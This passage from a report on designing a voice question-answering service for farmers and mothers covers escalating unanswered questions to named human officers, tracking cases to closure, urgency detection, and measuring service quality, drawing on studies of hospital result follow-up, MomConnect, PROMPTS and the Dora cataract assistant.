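Software can report that it delivered a message or that somebody opened it, but neither means that the person has accepted the work. In Houston, clinicians failed to follow up 7.3% of the alerts they had opened and 9.7% of those they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Opened alerts also disappeared from the clinician's list, so anyone who read one between patients and meant to deal with it later had to remember it.

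Abena Owusu should therefore accept a case with a deliberate action, such as pressing "I will answer this" after listening to the recording. The case should stay on her list until she has replied. The system needs one time limit for accepting and another for replying:

1. At 14:00 on Monday, the system creates the case, assigns it to Abena and alerts her.
2. If she hasn't accepted it by 16:00, the system makes Yaw Boateng the owner and tells both of them.
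3. If he hasn't accepted it by 10:00 on Tuesday, the system assigns it to their manager and phones her.
4. If the case has an owner but no reply by 15:00, the system alerts the owner and the manager.

The limits come from working backwards from the promised time, because a deputy who receives the case at 16:55 on Tuesday can't do much with it. Each reassignment has to replace the old owner in a single step, since a case with two owners has the same weakness as the double alerts. If Abena later opens the case, she should see that it now belongs to Yaw. Kwaku should also hear about the change, because he is expecting a message from Abena.

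The third step uses a phone call because a manager can easily overlook one more notification. In Houston, the odds of a missed follow-up were much lower when the radiologist also spoke to a clinician (odds ratio 0.12). This figure overstates the benefit of talking, since Singh and colleagues thought radiologists probably called only about emergencies. After the researchers phoned clinicians about the 92 missed results, half of the patients had appropriate follow-up within a week, though there was no comparison group without calls.

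After someone accepts the question, the farmer may still lack an answer he can use, so the system has to follow the case until it closes.

### What the CHAP protocol offers

Most organisations build these steps separately into their ticketing software, chat channels and spreadsheets. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a common format for them in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*. CHAP is an open draft standard, published in June 2026, for work that people and AI agents share. A program called the coordinator checks each message, updates the task and adds an entry to a log that nobody is supposed to alter. It makes the update and the log entry together, so every handover is recorded.

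In CHAP, an agent's decision not to answer is a separate event with a stated category, such as insufficient evidence, so a timeout can't be mistaken for a deliberate refusal. The table compares what CHAP offers with what an approved-answer service needs.

| Need | What CHAP offers | What the service must add |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | Escalation to a person or a group | A rule that turns every group into one name |
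| A clean handover | A proposal that the recipient must accept before the tasks move | A rule for what happens if nobody accepts |
| Time limits | A deadline field, and a way to record automatic escalation | The limits and the order of deputies |
| A case record | Typed records that can link to outside evidence | Fields for audio, alternative transcripts and rejected texts |

The first row matters most. In one of CHAP's worked examples, a shift leader hands three support tickets to a whole incoming shift. In another, a company's question-answering bot asks the entire human resources team about parental leave for adoption. A farm service that copied these examples would keep an excellent log, but its questions would go to a shared inbox rather than to a named person.

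In the parental leave example, the bot defaults to "needs case by case" if nobody on the team replies by the deadline. That default is harmless, but a default such as "same advice as for black pod" would give farming advice that no officer had approved. For an approved-answer service, the only safe response to silence is to reassign the question. When somebody on the team does reply, the bot saves the answer for future questions after a single tap, with no second reviewer. An approved library needs a proper review before it reuses a reply.

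Shahid and colleagues provide two working versions of the software, and both pass the same set of tests. This shows that both versions follow the format, but it doesn't show that callers get answers sooner. The researchers list trials in real organisations and a version from an independent team as future work. Until such trials exist, a small service could reasonably borrow CHAP's events and keep them in an ordinary database.

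### Consent and the caller's data

To escalate a question, the service sends a recording of the caller's voice to another person, which callers may not expect from an automated assistant. The welcome message should say, in the caller's language, that an officer may listen to questions the assistant can't answer. A written privacy policy won't inform a farmer who doesn't read comfortably. If a caller doesn't agree, the assistant can give them a number to call instead of forwarding the recording.

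The officer needs the recording, but someone who helps her, such as a plant disease specialist, may need only the photograph and a short summary. The software can deliver the reply through the service's own WhatsApp account, so the officer never has to see Kwaku's phone number. Alerts on her phone should show only a case number and a deadline, because anyone nearby can read a lock screen.

An officer's local knowledge is useful, but she may also recognise the caller. This rarely matters when the question is about cocoa pods, but when a teenager asks about contraception, the nurse on duty may be a neighbour or an aunt who could still recognise the caller's voice after the name is removed from the record. A health service should let callers choose someone from another district before it shares the recording, even if the reply takes longer.

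An audit log that nobody can alter conflicts with a caller's wish to have a recording deleted. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that CHAP hasn't solved this, and mention the right to erasure in European data protection law. They advise keeping sensitive content in a separate store and putting only a link or a hash in the log. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The service can then delete Kwaku's recording and keep the entry showing when it escalated his question and who accepted it. A plain hash doesn't protect a phone number, because a computer can hash every possible number and look for the match, so the log should use a random case number instead.

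## How is an escalated question followed until it is closed?

When Abena Owusu accepts Kwaku's question, he still has no answer, so the service has to follow the case until he has heard a reply he can use. A simple way to do this is to give each case one of five states and move it to the next only when a specific event occurs.

| State | Event that moves the case into this state |
|---|---|
| Opened | The system creates the case record and assigns an owner. |
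| Acknowledged | The owner listens to the recording and accepts the case. |
| Answered | The owner sends a reply to the question itself. |
| Received by the caller | The caller plays the voice message or hears the reply by phone. |
| Closed | The caller confirms that the reply answers the question, or the owner records another permitted reason. |

Cases can also move back to an earlier stage. If the reply covers spraying but not whether to remove the pod, Kwaku can say so, and his case returns to "acknowledged". A case that passes to a new owner returns to "opened" until that person accepts it.

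The service has to define the permitted reasons for closing a case narrowly, or staff will use them to clear their lists. *Analysis of Radiology Report Recommendation Characteristics and Rate of Recommended Action Performance* (White, Aronson and colleagues, 2022) checked whether a Boston primary care practice had acted on radiologists' recommendations. The study counted a case as closed if someone had carried out the recommendation, a doctor had recorded why it was unnecessary, or the patient had refused it or died. If the patient had only missed the appointment, the case stayed open. A farm service could close a case when the farmer withdraws the question, but not when he doesn't pick up the phone. After several failed attempts the owner may have to stop trying, and the service should count that case as "not reached", separately from the closed ones.

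### Why "sent" is not "closed"

Hospitals have studied this problem for years because a test result is useless if nobody acts on it. In closed-loop communication, the sender's job continues until there is evidence that the message arrived and had its intended effect. Wright, Lennox and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures*, write that someone must send the result and the right person must receive it, acknowledge it and act on it.

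A question can be sent without reaching the right person, and nobody may notice. At the Houston veterans' centre where researchers had studied double alerts, 40% of positive results from a bowel cancer screening test had no recorded response after two weeks. Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009) traced the cause in *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*. Patients often returned their test cards without a doctor's name, so the laboratory entered one of its own staff as the person who had ordered the test. The software should also have alerted the patient's regular doctor, but a wrong setting meant it alerted only the laboratory. More than a third of the positive results never reached the doctor.

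Clinicians had failed to follow up 29.9% of these misdirected results within 30 days, compared with 4.5% of the others. After the hospital corrected the setting, the first figure fell to 5.4% and stayed low for the four months of monitoring. The rate for the other results barely changed, so the correction probably caused the drop. A farm service could have the same fault for months if its software kept assigning cases to an officer who had left. Staff can look for it by sending a test question every morning and comparing the number of cases the system created with the number that appeared on officers' lists.

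Acknowledgement is easier to enforce, but it proves less. In *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results*, Li, Paoloni and colleagues (2020) compared one month before with one month after an Australian emergency department made electronic acknowledgement compulsory. The share of radiology reports with a recorded acknowledgement rose from 70.6% to 100%. The researchers couldn't tell whether patients got better care, and they suggested making doctors choose a follow-up action from a list instead of clicking a button. On a farm line, Abena could accept a case by choosing "I can answer now", "I need a photograph" or "I need a specialist".

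White and colleagues found that most failures came later. Of 593 recommendations, 75 were still open. In 43 of these, the doctors and the patient had agreed on a plan, but nobody had ordered the test or booked the appointment. Only six were open because the patient had cancelled or not turned up. Agreement evidently isn't enough without a dated next step, so a farm service can require one whenever an officer accepts a case without answering it.

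Staff often cannot tell whether the final step, from the professional to the patient, has happened. None of the British general practices in *Routine failures in the process for blood testing* could detect whether a result had reached the patient, and staff often learned that one was missing only when the patient rang to ask for it. A farmer who expects little from the service may never ring, so a missing answer could go unnoticed.

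People also disagree about when their responsibility ends. Clinicians whom Wright and colleagues interviewed were unsure whether an emergency doctor had done enough by sending a result to the patient's regular doctor. *Communicating blood test results in primary care*, a research review, found similar confusion among staff and patients. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* gives an example of what can follow. A night-shift doctor ordered a urine test for a child, and the team that sent the child home the next day didn't know a result was due. The test showed an infection, nobody followed it up, and the child came back needing intensive care. On a farm line, the rule is that an officer keeps a case until a colleague accepts it, which should prevent this.

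### Kwaku's case from Monday to Thursday

In this invented log, Abena accepts the case on time but misses the deadline for a reply.

| Time | Event | State |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 5 October, 14:00 | The system creates the case and assigns it to Abena. The assistant promises Kwaku a reply by 17:00 on Tuesday. | Opened |
| 14:20 | Kwaku sends a photograph. | Opened |
| 15:10 | Abena listens to the recording and accepts the case. | Acknowledged |
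| Tuesday 6 October, 09:30 | Abena can't identify the fibres and sends the photograph to a plant disease specialist. | Acknowledged |
| 15:00 | The system alerts Abena and her manager that Kwaku has no reply. | Acknowledged |
| 16:40 | Abena tells Kwaku that the specialist is still looking and promises an answer by noon on Wednesday. | Acknowledged |
| 17:00 | The system records a missed deadline. | Acknowledged |
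| Wednesday 7 October, 10:50 | The specialist has replied, and Abena sends Kwaku her answer. | Answered |
| 19:05 | Kwaku plays the message. | Received by the caller |
| Thursday 8 October, 08:30 | Kwaku confirms that he knows what to do with the pod. | Closed |

Abena's message at 16:40 on Tuesday was considerate, but it didn't answer the question. If the software counted any outgoing message as a reply, it would show that she had answered 20 minutes early. The real answer came 17 hours and 50 minutes late. The record should therefore keep the original deadline and add the new promise of noon on Wednesday beside it.

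On Wednesday, more than eight hours passed before Kwaku played the message. If he still hadn't played it by the next morning, the system should have asked Abena to phone him. He may not have understood the message even after playing it, so the last check is to ask him something like "What will you do with the pod?" His answer shows whether he understood, whereas he might say yes to "Did you get my message?" just to be polite. After a refusal, Neuralis wants its pilot team to record whether each farmer understood what would happen next. The same check is useful after a reply.

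### Checking the replies that people write

A closed case can still contain bad advice, because Kwaku is no better at spotting an officer's mistake than the assistant's. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from the helpdesk of MomConnect, the South African service for mothers. At the time, four full-time staff handled its text messages, choosing from 114 standard replies to common questions or writing their own if none was suitable.

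Researchers evaluated the helpdesk in 2018, using a random sample of 481 English messages from the 65,768 it had received between October 2016 and July 2017. They judged 391 of the replies satisfactory. Of the other 90 (18.7%), they judged 80 suboptimal, meaning inappropriate or incomplete, and 10 incorrect. The median response time was 4.0 hours.

Like a matcher, the staff had to find a standard reply that fitted or recognise that none did. Some of the 90 poor replies may well have been near-misses chosen by staff, but the researchers didn't count these separately. Faster replies weren't clearly better or worse. The median response time was 2.1 hours for suboptimal replies and 4.5 hours for satisfactory ones, but this difference could be due to chance.

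The researchers also searched all the messages for reports of mistreatment at health facilities and found 32. In 23 cases, the helpdesk thanked the woman and promised to log her complaint. In three, it directed her back to the clinic where staff had mistreated her. The researchers measured response time up to the first reply, so a thank-you message counted as a response just as a full answer did.

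These results are old, cover only messages in English and come from one helpdesk, so 18.7% isn't a general error rate for people. But they show that a service can't assume its officers are always right. In the earlier threshold formula, h is the chance that the officer's reply is wrong. For MomConnect, h would be about 2% if only incorrect replies count and about 19% if incomplete and inappropriate ones do too. A service using the formula has to decide which replies count as wrong and then measure h.

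Each month, a second officer should check a sample of replies by listening to the caller's recording and judging each reply without knowing who gave it. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how many replies are poor. If 9 of 50 are poor, the true share could be between about 10% and 31%. That is enough to find officers who need help with a topic, but not to rank them.

MomConnect has grown since then. Barron, Peter and colleagues reported an average of 250 queries a day in *Mobile health messaging service and helpdesk for South African mothers (MomConnect)*. After the service moved to WhatsApp, it received more than 1,000 a day, according to Reach Digital Health's *The Power of Dialogue*. Reach developed the service's Ask-A-Question software with IDinsight and reports that it had handled over 880,000 questions by 2025, matching them to standard answers with 83% accuracy. About 100,000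 urgent queries had needed staff by May 2025. *AI Powered Personalisation at Scale* gives a lower total of over 600,000 questions by the same month, so roughly 11% or 17% of questions were urgent and needed staff, depending on which total is right.

Reach concludes that mothers are "consistently getting the right information", which is hard to reconcile with a matcher that is wrong about one time in six. *How does it work?*, from South Africa's National Department of Health, explains that questions the automated system can't answer go to helpdesk operators, and ITU's *MomConnect*, a project entry from 2026, describes a "human-operated helpdesk" with over 280,000 active monthly users. The newer figures cover volume and the software's accuracy but not the speed or quality of the operators' replies, so the 2018 results remain the better guide to those.

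### Sorting cases by cause

After a case closes, a reviewer should record why the assistant refused the question. She can find out in three steps:

1. She listens to the recording and corrects the transcript.
2. She searches the library for a text that answers the corrected question. If there is none, the cause is "no approved answer".
3. If there is one, she runs the corrected transcript through the system. If the system now chooses the text, the cause is "misheard". If it still refuses, the cause is "badly matched".

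The order matters because a question can be both misheard and missing from the library. If the reviewer stopped at the first transcription error, the service might spend months improving its recogniser and then refuse the same question again.

She records lateness separately, since any of these cases can also have a slow owner.

| Cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| Misheard | Add the word to the recogniser's vocabulary, or collect more recordings of farmers using it |
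| Badly matched | Add local names and phrasings to the text's record, or correct the check that rejected it |
| No approved answer | Write a text, if one could answer the question without a visit or a photograph |
| Late owner | Change the rota, the workload or the access to specialists |

Kwaku's case is recorded as "no approved answer" and "late". Abena accepted it within 70 minutes, so sending her more reminders would achieve little. The delay came from the specialist, who had no deadline and no deputy.

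A single case rarely justifies a repair. Suppose that, of 100 refusals in a month, 50 were misheard questions, 15 were badly matched and 35 had no approved answer. Writing new approved answers could prevent at most 35 of those refusals, and fewer if some of the 35 farmers needed someone to look at their trees.

### Turning a reply into an approved answer

Abena's reply shouldn't go straight into the library, even if it was right. She wrote it for one farmer after seeing his photograph, and the next caller who mentions pale fibres may have a different problem. A flawed reply would also reach every caller whose question matched it, and if replies were of the quality found at MomConnect, about 19 of every 100 copied would be flawed.

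A safer route starts with several similar cases. An editor removes the callers' personal details and drafts a text that states when the advice applies and when it doesn't. The draft for pale fibres might need a follow-up question, or the agronomist might reject it because she thinks only an inspection can settle the matter. If she approves the content, the translator prepares the spoken Twi, and a second Twi speaker checks that the recording matches what the agronomist approved. The editor then records the products, quantities and expiry dates needed for later checks.

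The text still isn't ready to release, because adding it changes how the system handles other questions. For example, a farmer might ask about pale threads on beans drying in the sun when the library has nothing on them. Before the addition, the closest text scored 0.55 and the system refused. The new text, on pale fibres near the beans, scores 0.88. It is a near-miss, and only the later checks stop the system from wrongly accepting it.

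A new text can also cause false refusals. For example, a question about black pod may have matched one text far better than any other. If the new text on pale fibres scores almost as high, the smaller gap lowers the match confidence, and the system may refuse a question it used to answer correctly.

The matcher could confuse a new text with any text already in the library, so adding one creates 20 new pairs that could be mixed up in a library of 20, and 200 in a library of 200. Most pairs will be harmless, but the editors can't know which without testing them.

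They should therefore rerun the whole test set, not just questions about the new subject. First, people must rejudge every question whose right outcome was "refuse". Kwaku's question is one of these, and if the new text answers it, a refusal is now a mistake. The editors should also add near-misses for the new text, such as the question about drying beans, and examine every question whose result has changed since the last version.

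Some new texts will do more harm than good. Suppose, as before, that a wrong answer is as bad as 20 refusals. Replacing a refusal with a right answer then removes the harm of one refusal, while replacing a right refusal with a wrong answer adds the harm of 20 − 1 = 19. The text therefore has to produce more than 19 right answers for every wrong one to improve the service. If it helps ten farmers a month and misleads one, the service is better without it, and the editors should narrow the text or make the assistant ask a question before using it.

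### Measuring the service

A manager needs a few figures that cover both the assistant and the people behind it.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledgement | Median time from opening to acceptance, and the time for the slowest tenth | Officers can accept cases without starting on them |
| Time to closure | The same two figures, from opening to closure | Cases that never close drop out |
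| Share closed | Cases closed within three days, out of all those opened | Officers can close cases too early, so reopened cases need their own count |
| False refusals | Share of a random sample of refusals for which the library had a fitting text | Reviewers may overlook a text |
| False acceptances | Share of a random sample of answered questions for which the text didn't fit | Small samples miss rare errors |

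An average time to closure can hide large differences between departments. At the hospital that sent the child home, doctors took 8.4 days on average to mark a result as "done", but the figure ranged from 0.4 days in one department to 44 in another. The average also leaves out cases that are still open. If nine cases close in one day each and a tenth is still open after a month, the average is one day.

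Automatic counts can also understate how many cases were closed. White and colleagues could confirm from test and appointment data that 69.1% of the recommendations were closed. When they read the full medical records, the figure rose to 87.4%, mainly because doctors had made reasonable decisions recorded only in their notes. A farm service would have the same problem if officers answered farmers in person and forgot to update the case.

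### What each definition of success rewards

Neuralis plans to count questions answered or correctly escalated, whereas telephone services often count calls that never reach staff. The invented example below compares the two counts for 100 questions, 60 of which the library covers.

| | Refuses everything | Answers everything | Refuses when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 0 | 55 | 50 |
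| Wrong answers | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| False refusals | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Right refusals | 40 | 0 | 38 |
| Questions kept away from staff | 0% | 100% | 52% |
| Answered correctly or escalated for any reason | 100% | 55% | 98% |
| Answered correctly or escalated correctly | 40% | 55% | 88% |

If the manager rewards the team for keeping questions away from staff, the system that gives 45 wrong answers scores best. A farmer who sprays the wrong product and never calls again counts as a success. The team can improve its score by lowering the threshold or making it harder to ask for a person.

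Some callers may give up before their questions are answered. *A qualitative, participatory study to identify barriers and facilitators to women's uptake* examined national health hotlines in Malawi and Mozambique. Women described unanswered and disconnected calls, and some stopped trying. One had called four times. Some hotline agents also felt pressure to shorten calls because so many people were waiting. A target for closed cases could put similar pressure on an officer, who might send a standard reply when she should have asked for a photograph.

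Neuralis' definition is much better, but it depends on what counts as "answered" and "correctly". A system that answers everything scores 100% if nobody audits the answers, and so does a system that refuses everything if every escalation counts as correct. An escalation should count as correct only if the library had no fitting text and the farmer received a sound reply on time. By that standard, the service was right to refuse Kwaku's question, but the reply came late, so the service should report a failure at the reply stage.

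The number of questions that never reach staff is still worth recording because managers need it to plan the rota, but nobody's bonus should depend on it.

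## What more is needed where a wrong answer can do serious harm?

A pregnant woman calls a health line and says that she is bleeding. She may need an ambulance, and listening to a text on possible causes would delay her. Yet every test described so far would have the assistant read out that text, because it is the library's approved answer about bleeding in pregnancy, the transcript is accurate, and the verifier confirms that the text fits.

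A service that gets calls like hers has to check for danger before it looks for an answer.

### Checking urgency before matching

An urgency check should raise the alarm at a single sign of danger, even an uncertain one, whereas the matcher releases a text only if every check passes. For example, if the recogniser's best transcript has "feeding" and its second-best has "bleeding", the system should treat the call as urgent.

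If the urgency check fails or times out, the system can't assume the call is routine, so it should connect the caller to a person or play an emergency message. It also has to check every later message, because a caller may not mention bleeding until the assistant asks her to repeat herself.

*Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot for pregnant women in India that uses this order. The software first works out whether a message concerns pregnancy, the weeks after birth or a newborn, because the same symptom can mean different things in each case. During pregnancy, it treats a severe headache with changes in vision as a crisis, because this may point to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood pressure disorder. After the birth, it treats the same symptoms as needing care that day.

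Fixed rules then look for explicit danger signs, such as severe bleeding or loss of consciousness, and a similarity search looks for vaguer descriptions of them. If either finds one, the woman gets a message experts wrote in advance. The other questions go to a language model, which answers from medical guidelines and can still escalate.

The researchers tested the chatbot on 150 questions they generated from expert-written patient profiles. The split between the first two rows follows from the published percentages.

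| What the woman needed | Chatbot escalated | Chatbot did not escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Help immediately | 43 | 2 |
| Care the same day | 35 | 10 |
| No urgent care | 9 | 51 |

Emergencies made up 60% of the messages in this test, far more than on a working service. If only 20 of every 1,000 messages were emergencies and the error rates stayed the same, the chatbot would catch about 17 of them, miss about 3 and raise 147 false alarms. Nine in ten alarms would therefore be false.

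The chatbot sent only four emergency messages in response to 781 real questions, and three maternal health experts agreed with all four. This is reassuring about false alarms, but it doesn't show how many emergencies the chatbot missed, because the experts checked the routing of only the 17 questions that had triggered a prewritten reply. Among those 17, the chatbot had refused as off-topic a vague description of pain that might have been a crisis. The experts also rated 59 ordinary answers and found no serious safety problems, but with so few answers, the true rate of such problems could be as high as 6%.

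How many false alarms a service should accept depends, like the threshold for answering, on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing an emergency is as bad as 200 needless trips to hospital, the service should escalate any message with more than about a 0.5% chance (1/201) of being an emergency. Needless trips still do harm, since a family may have to borrow money for transport at night, and a woman sent to hospital twice for nothing may ignore the third warning.

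The check also depends on how people write or speak. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 3,156 WhatsApp messages about mothers and newborns in English, five Indian languages and Nepali. Many people type the Indian languages and Nepali in the Roman alphabet with improvised spelling, such as "goindice" for jaundice. On average, the models scored 5 to 12 points lower on these messages than on those in native script, using F1, a 100-point measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The models often understood a romanised message but still mislabelled it. The exact scores are uncertain because the labels counted as correct came from a vote among three of the tested models, which also saw a medical worker's reply when voting.

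Khullar and colleagues didn't test speech, but poor transcripts have a similar problem with unfamiliar spellings. They also gave the models a third label, "insufficient information", for messages too vague to classify. On a voice line, that label should trigger one direct question, such as "Are you bleeding now?", then the emergency message if the reply is still unclear.

### What IDinsight and Jacaranda Health report

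IDinsight built an urgency model for the MomConnect helpdesk by adapting Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, as Zhao and Samey describe in *Enhancing Maternal Healthcare*. The model receives a woman's message and a list of danger signs, such as "Bad headache that won't go away" and "Baby moves less". It returns the sign that fits best, or "NOT URGENT", with a probability and a reason.

Real messages were too sensitive to use freely, so the team studied about 4,000 of them and had another language model write about 13,000 imitations. The team then discarded any imitation that didn't clearly match its intended danger sign. This left the training data short of ambiguous messages, and Zhao and Samey found that several of the model's mistakes were on ambiguous ones.

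IDinsight's *Gemma-2-2b-it Urgency Detection Model Card* reports 87% accuracy on 3,000 private test messages, compared with 92% for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. The Gemma model is for English only. Reach Digital Health claims that MomConnect's working service detects urgency with 85% accuracy. The 87% and 85% figures are self-reported.

Accuracy is a poor measure of an urgency check. According to Reach, roughly 11% of MomConnect's questions were urgent and needed staff. A program that labelled every message "not urgent" would be right about 89% of the time while missing every urgent one. A manager needs to know how many urgent messages the model misses, and neither organisation gives that number.

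IDinsight also reports the AUC, which is the chance that the model scores a random urgent message above a random routine one. The AUC is 0.84, so the model ranks about one pair in six the wrong way round. The model's probabilities come in steps of 0.05, which is too coarse for a very cautious threshold because they can't separate a 0.5% chance of an emergency from a 2% chance.

A service can also detect urgency by measuring how similar each message is to a list of danger signs. IDinsight's *Urgency Detection* documents this option, but its wording appears to reverse the rule by counting a message as urgent when its distance from the danger signs is above the limit. A larger distance means less similarity, so a team that followed this literally would flag questions about baby names and miss messages about bleeding. This is probably a mistake in the documentation, but a few test messages before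 launch would show how the rule actually works.

Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, runs PROMPTS, a text-message service for mothers. It handles more than 15,000 questions a day and passes higher-risk ones to nurses, according to the organisation's entry in MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*. The Rockefeller Foundation, which funds the work, gives an earlier figure of 10,000 to 12,000 a day, with about 30% going to around a dozen nurses. If all twelve worked eight hours every day, each would have less than two minutes per question. At that rate, a message about bleeding could wait three hours behind 100 others in one nurse's queue, so the software has to move it to the front.

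*A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya*, by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, describes a triage model that PROMPTS adopted in June 2022. The model estimates the chance that a message belongs to each of 58 categories, multiplies each chance by a risk score that experts assigned, and adds the results. A message with a 70% chance of being about diet (risk 1) and a 30% chance of being about bleeding (risk 100) scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 100, or 30.7. It goes ahead of a message that is certainly about mild back pain (risk 10). A system that used only the most likely category would have filed the first message under diet.

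The model's F1 score across all categories was 77.4 out of 100. In early field tests it was about 17% more accurate at predicting high-risk conditions than the software it replaced.

Reported response times for Jacaranda's service vary. In *Helpdesk Stories*, Jacaranda Health promises that staff can talk directly with a mother within an hour of an urgent message. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives a response time of one minute for high-priority cases, but in its description of the service, not in its results. The two figures may refer to different periods, or one minute may be the time to a first text and one hour the time to a later phone call.

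Vatsa and colleagues ran a randomised trial of PROMPTS with 6,139 women at 40 health facilities. Women at half of the facilities were invited to join. They later knew slightly more about their health than the other women, prepared slightly better for birth and sought more routine care. The trial found no clear effect on whether women sought care for danger signs. The estimated change was between −0.01 and 0.08 standard deviations, which ranges from no effect to a small benefit.

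The trial doesn't show that the urgency model failed, because it tested the whole service, including reminders and weekly advice. It also relied on women's own reports and was too small to detect changes in health. But for now, most of the evidence that urgent messages reach help faster through PROMPTS comes from Jacaranda.

### What the caller should hear

At night, PROMPTS replies to some emergencies automatically. In Jacaranda Health's *Faith's Story*, the husband of a woman nine weeks pregnant texted at 9pm that there was a lot of blood. The reply said that bleeding was a warning sign and might mean a miscarriage, advised them to go to hospital, and asked, "Would you like an ambulance?" He answered yes, and the software sent the details to an ambulance company. Jacaranda reports that the ambulance came in 20 minutes and that nearly 900 women got emergency help this way in one year. A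 charity naturally picks its best story, but the design is sound because the reply didn't depend on a nurse being awake and it offered a way to reach the hospital.

A spoken version should put the instruction first, since a frightened caller may hang up early. It might run like this, with an invented name and with wording that a clinician would have to approve:

> "Go to the nearest hospital now. Bleeding in pregnancy can be dangerous. If you can't get there, say 'ambulance' and I will connect you. Nurse Efua Addo has your message and will phone you, but don't wait for her call."

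Unlike the refusal for Kwaku, this message doesn't begin by repeating the question. If the system has misheard, the woman can say so after she knows what to do. The message also leaves out the causes of bleeding, because she would do the same thing whatever the cause.

The last sentence matters most when the owner can't reply in time. Nurse Addo may be asleep or on another call, so nothing the woman needs to do should depend on the nurse's reply. The service should be equally open about delays in less urgent cases.

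| Situation | What the caller hears |
|---|---|
| She needs care today, but no nurse is free until tomorrow | "Please go to a clinic today. Our nurse can't reply before tomorrow morning, and that is too long to wait." |
| The ambulance line doesn't answer | "I can't reach the ambulance service. Ask someone to take you to hospital now. I will keep trying." |
| The question isn't urgent, but the officer will miss the deadline | "Abena Owusu can't answer by five o'clock today. You will hear from her by noon tomorrow." |

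The service has to be able to do what these messages promise. Staff should ring the emergency numbers regularly from the regions where callers live, because a number that works in the capital may not work elsewhere. Translators need to prepare the recordings in every language before launch. Jha and colleagues wrote their emergency messages only in English, so women who asked in Hindi or Assamese got them in English.

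After the message has played, the nurse should still phone to find out whether the woman reached the hospital. Jacaranda Health reports that in another case of bleeding, its staff checked a couple of days later how the woman was and what care she had received.

Emergency alerts are a partial exception to the rule that each case should have one named owner. *Designing and Implementing an Innovative SMS-based alert system (RapidSMS-MCH) to monitor pregnancy* describes an older system in Rwanda, in which village health workers report danger signs by text message. The software simultaneously alerts the nearest ambulance driver and the manager of the health facility, and sends the health worker instructions to follow in the meantime. In the Houston hospital study, double alerts were associated with more missed follow-ups, but there either clinician could have done the follow-up. An ambulance driver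 has no reason to think that the manager will fetch the patient. Someone still has to be responsible for the whole case, since the ambulance might break down.

### Dora's calls after cataract surgery

The urgency checks above have to find danger signs in whatever a caller mentions. Dora, a telephone assistant from the British company Ufonia, has an easier task. It phones patients after cataract surgery and asks about five symptoms: redness, pain, reduced vision, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across the view). Because Dora asks the questions, it has to recognise only a limited range of replies, and a patient can't leave out one of these symptoms just because she didn't know it mattered.

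In the Dutch version, Dora lets the patient repeat or rephrase an unclear reply up to twice. If information about a symptom is still missing, or the patient asks something Dora can't answer, it records a possible concern and recommends that a clinician review the case. This is failing closed, except that the case goes to a clinician even if the patient never asked for one.

Wanten, Bauer and colleagues tested this version with 105 patients in Maastricht (*Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, 2025). Some of the researchers work for Ufonia. One week after surgery, 87 patients had both a call from Dora and an ordinary call from a clinician who didn't know Dora's result.

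| | Clinician found a concern | Clinician found no concern |
|---|---|---|
| Dora recommended a review | 1 | 50 |
| Dora recommended no review | 0 | 36 |

Dora's sensitivity, the share of real concerns it flagged, was 100%, but this is based on a single patient, so the true value could be anywhere from about 21% to 100%. Its specificity, the share of patients without a concern that it cleared, was 41.9%. Dora cleared 36 patients without missing anything the clinicians found by phone, which could have saved a clinic about four in ten calls. This result is more useful than the sensitivity, because an assistant that flagged everyone would also have reached 100%.

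Four weeks after surgery, 98 patients completed another call and then had an eye examination. The examination led to unexpected changes in care for four patients whom Dora had cleared and whom the clinician reviewing the recordings had also missed. Three had inflammation but no symptoms, and one of those also had a fragment of the old lens left in the eye. The fourth had double vision that came from the other eye. Better speech recognition wouldn't have found the first three, because they had no symptoms to report. Wanten and colleagues conclude that Dora can replace a routine phone call but not the examination.

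Dora also made an error that a service for open questions could easily repeat. At week 1, two patients said they had floaters, but Dora didn't capture their replies and asked again. Both then said no, so Dora recorded no floaters. A system should keep the first reply and treat a contradiction as a sign of doubt.

An earlier British trial of Dora, which Wanten and colleagues summarise, found a sensitivity of 93.8% and a specificity of 86.3% against a supervising clinician's judgement. But ten patients whom both Dora and the clinician had discharged later needed an unexpected change in care.

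For the first British tests of Dora, de Pennington, Mole and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Safety and Acceptability of a Natural Language Artificial Intelligence Assistant* that an eye specialist listen to every call live and interrupt if Dora failed or collected too little information. The specialist could also send a patient to hospital the same day. Other services could copy this safeguard, but listening live takes as much staff time as making the calls, so it suits a pilot better than a permanent service.

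Dora's current English calls in Britain's National Health Service follow fixed rules, but a coming trial in ten languages will use a language model to hold the conversation, according to *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026). A fixed algorithm will still classify the symptoms, and a clinician will review its recommendation. Dora's earlier results may not carry over, because a language model can phrase a question differently each time and so get a different reply.

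The researchers also played a sample call to seven Turkish speakers in London. The listeners were willing to accept such calls for routine follow-up if patients knew when to expect one, could check that it was genuine and could reach a clinician about anything complicated. A farm or health line that phones people back should expect them to be just as suspicious of an unknown number.

### When a pesticide text is incomplete

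In Neuralis' design for AgriVoice, the system can't read out a text about pesticides if it lacks the dosage or the re-entry period, which is how long people must stay out of a sprayed area. This applies however well the text matches the question.

Suppose a farmer asks how to use a fungicide, and the text gives the right dose but no re-entry period. If the assistant read out the dose alone, the farmer could mix the product correctly, spray in the morning and send his children to gather pods in the afternoon. Partial answers led to the same kind of mistake in the 2018 medical experiment. Under the AgriVoice rule, the assistant refuses to answer, and an officer has to find the missing re-entry period.

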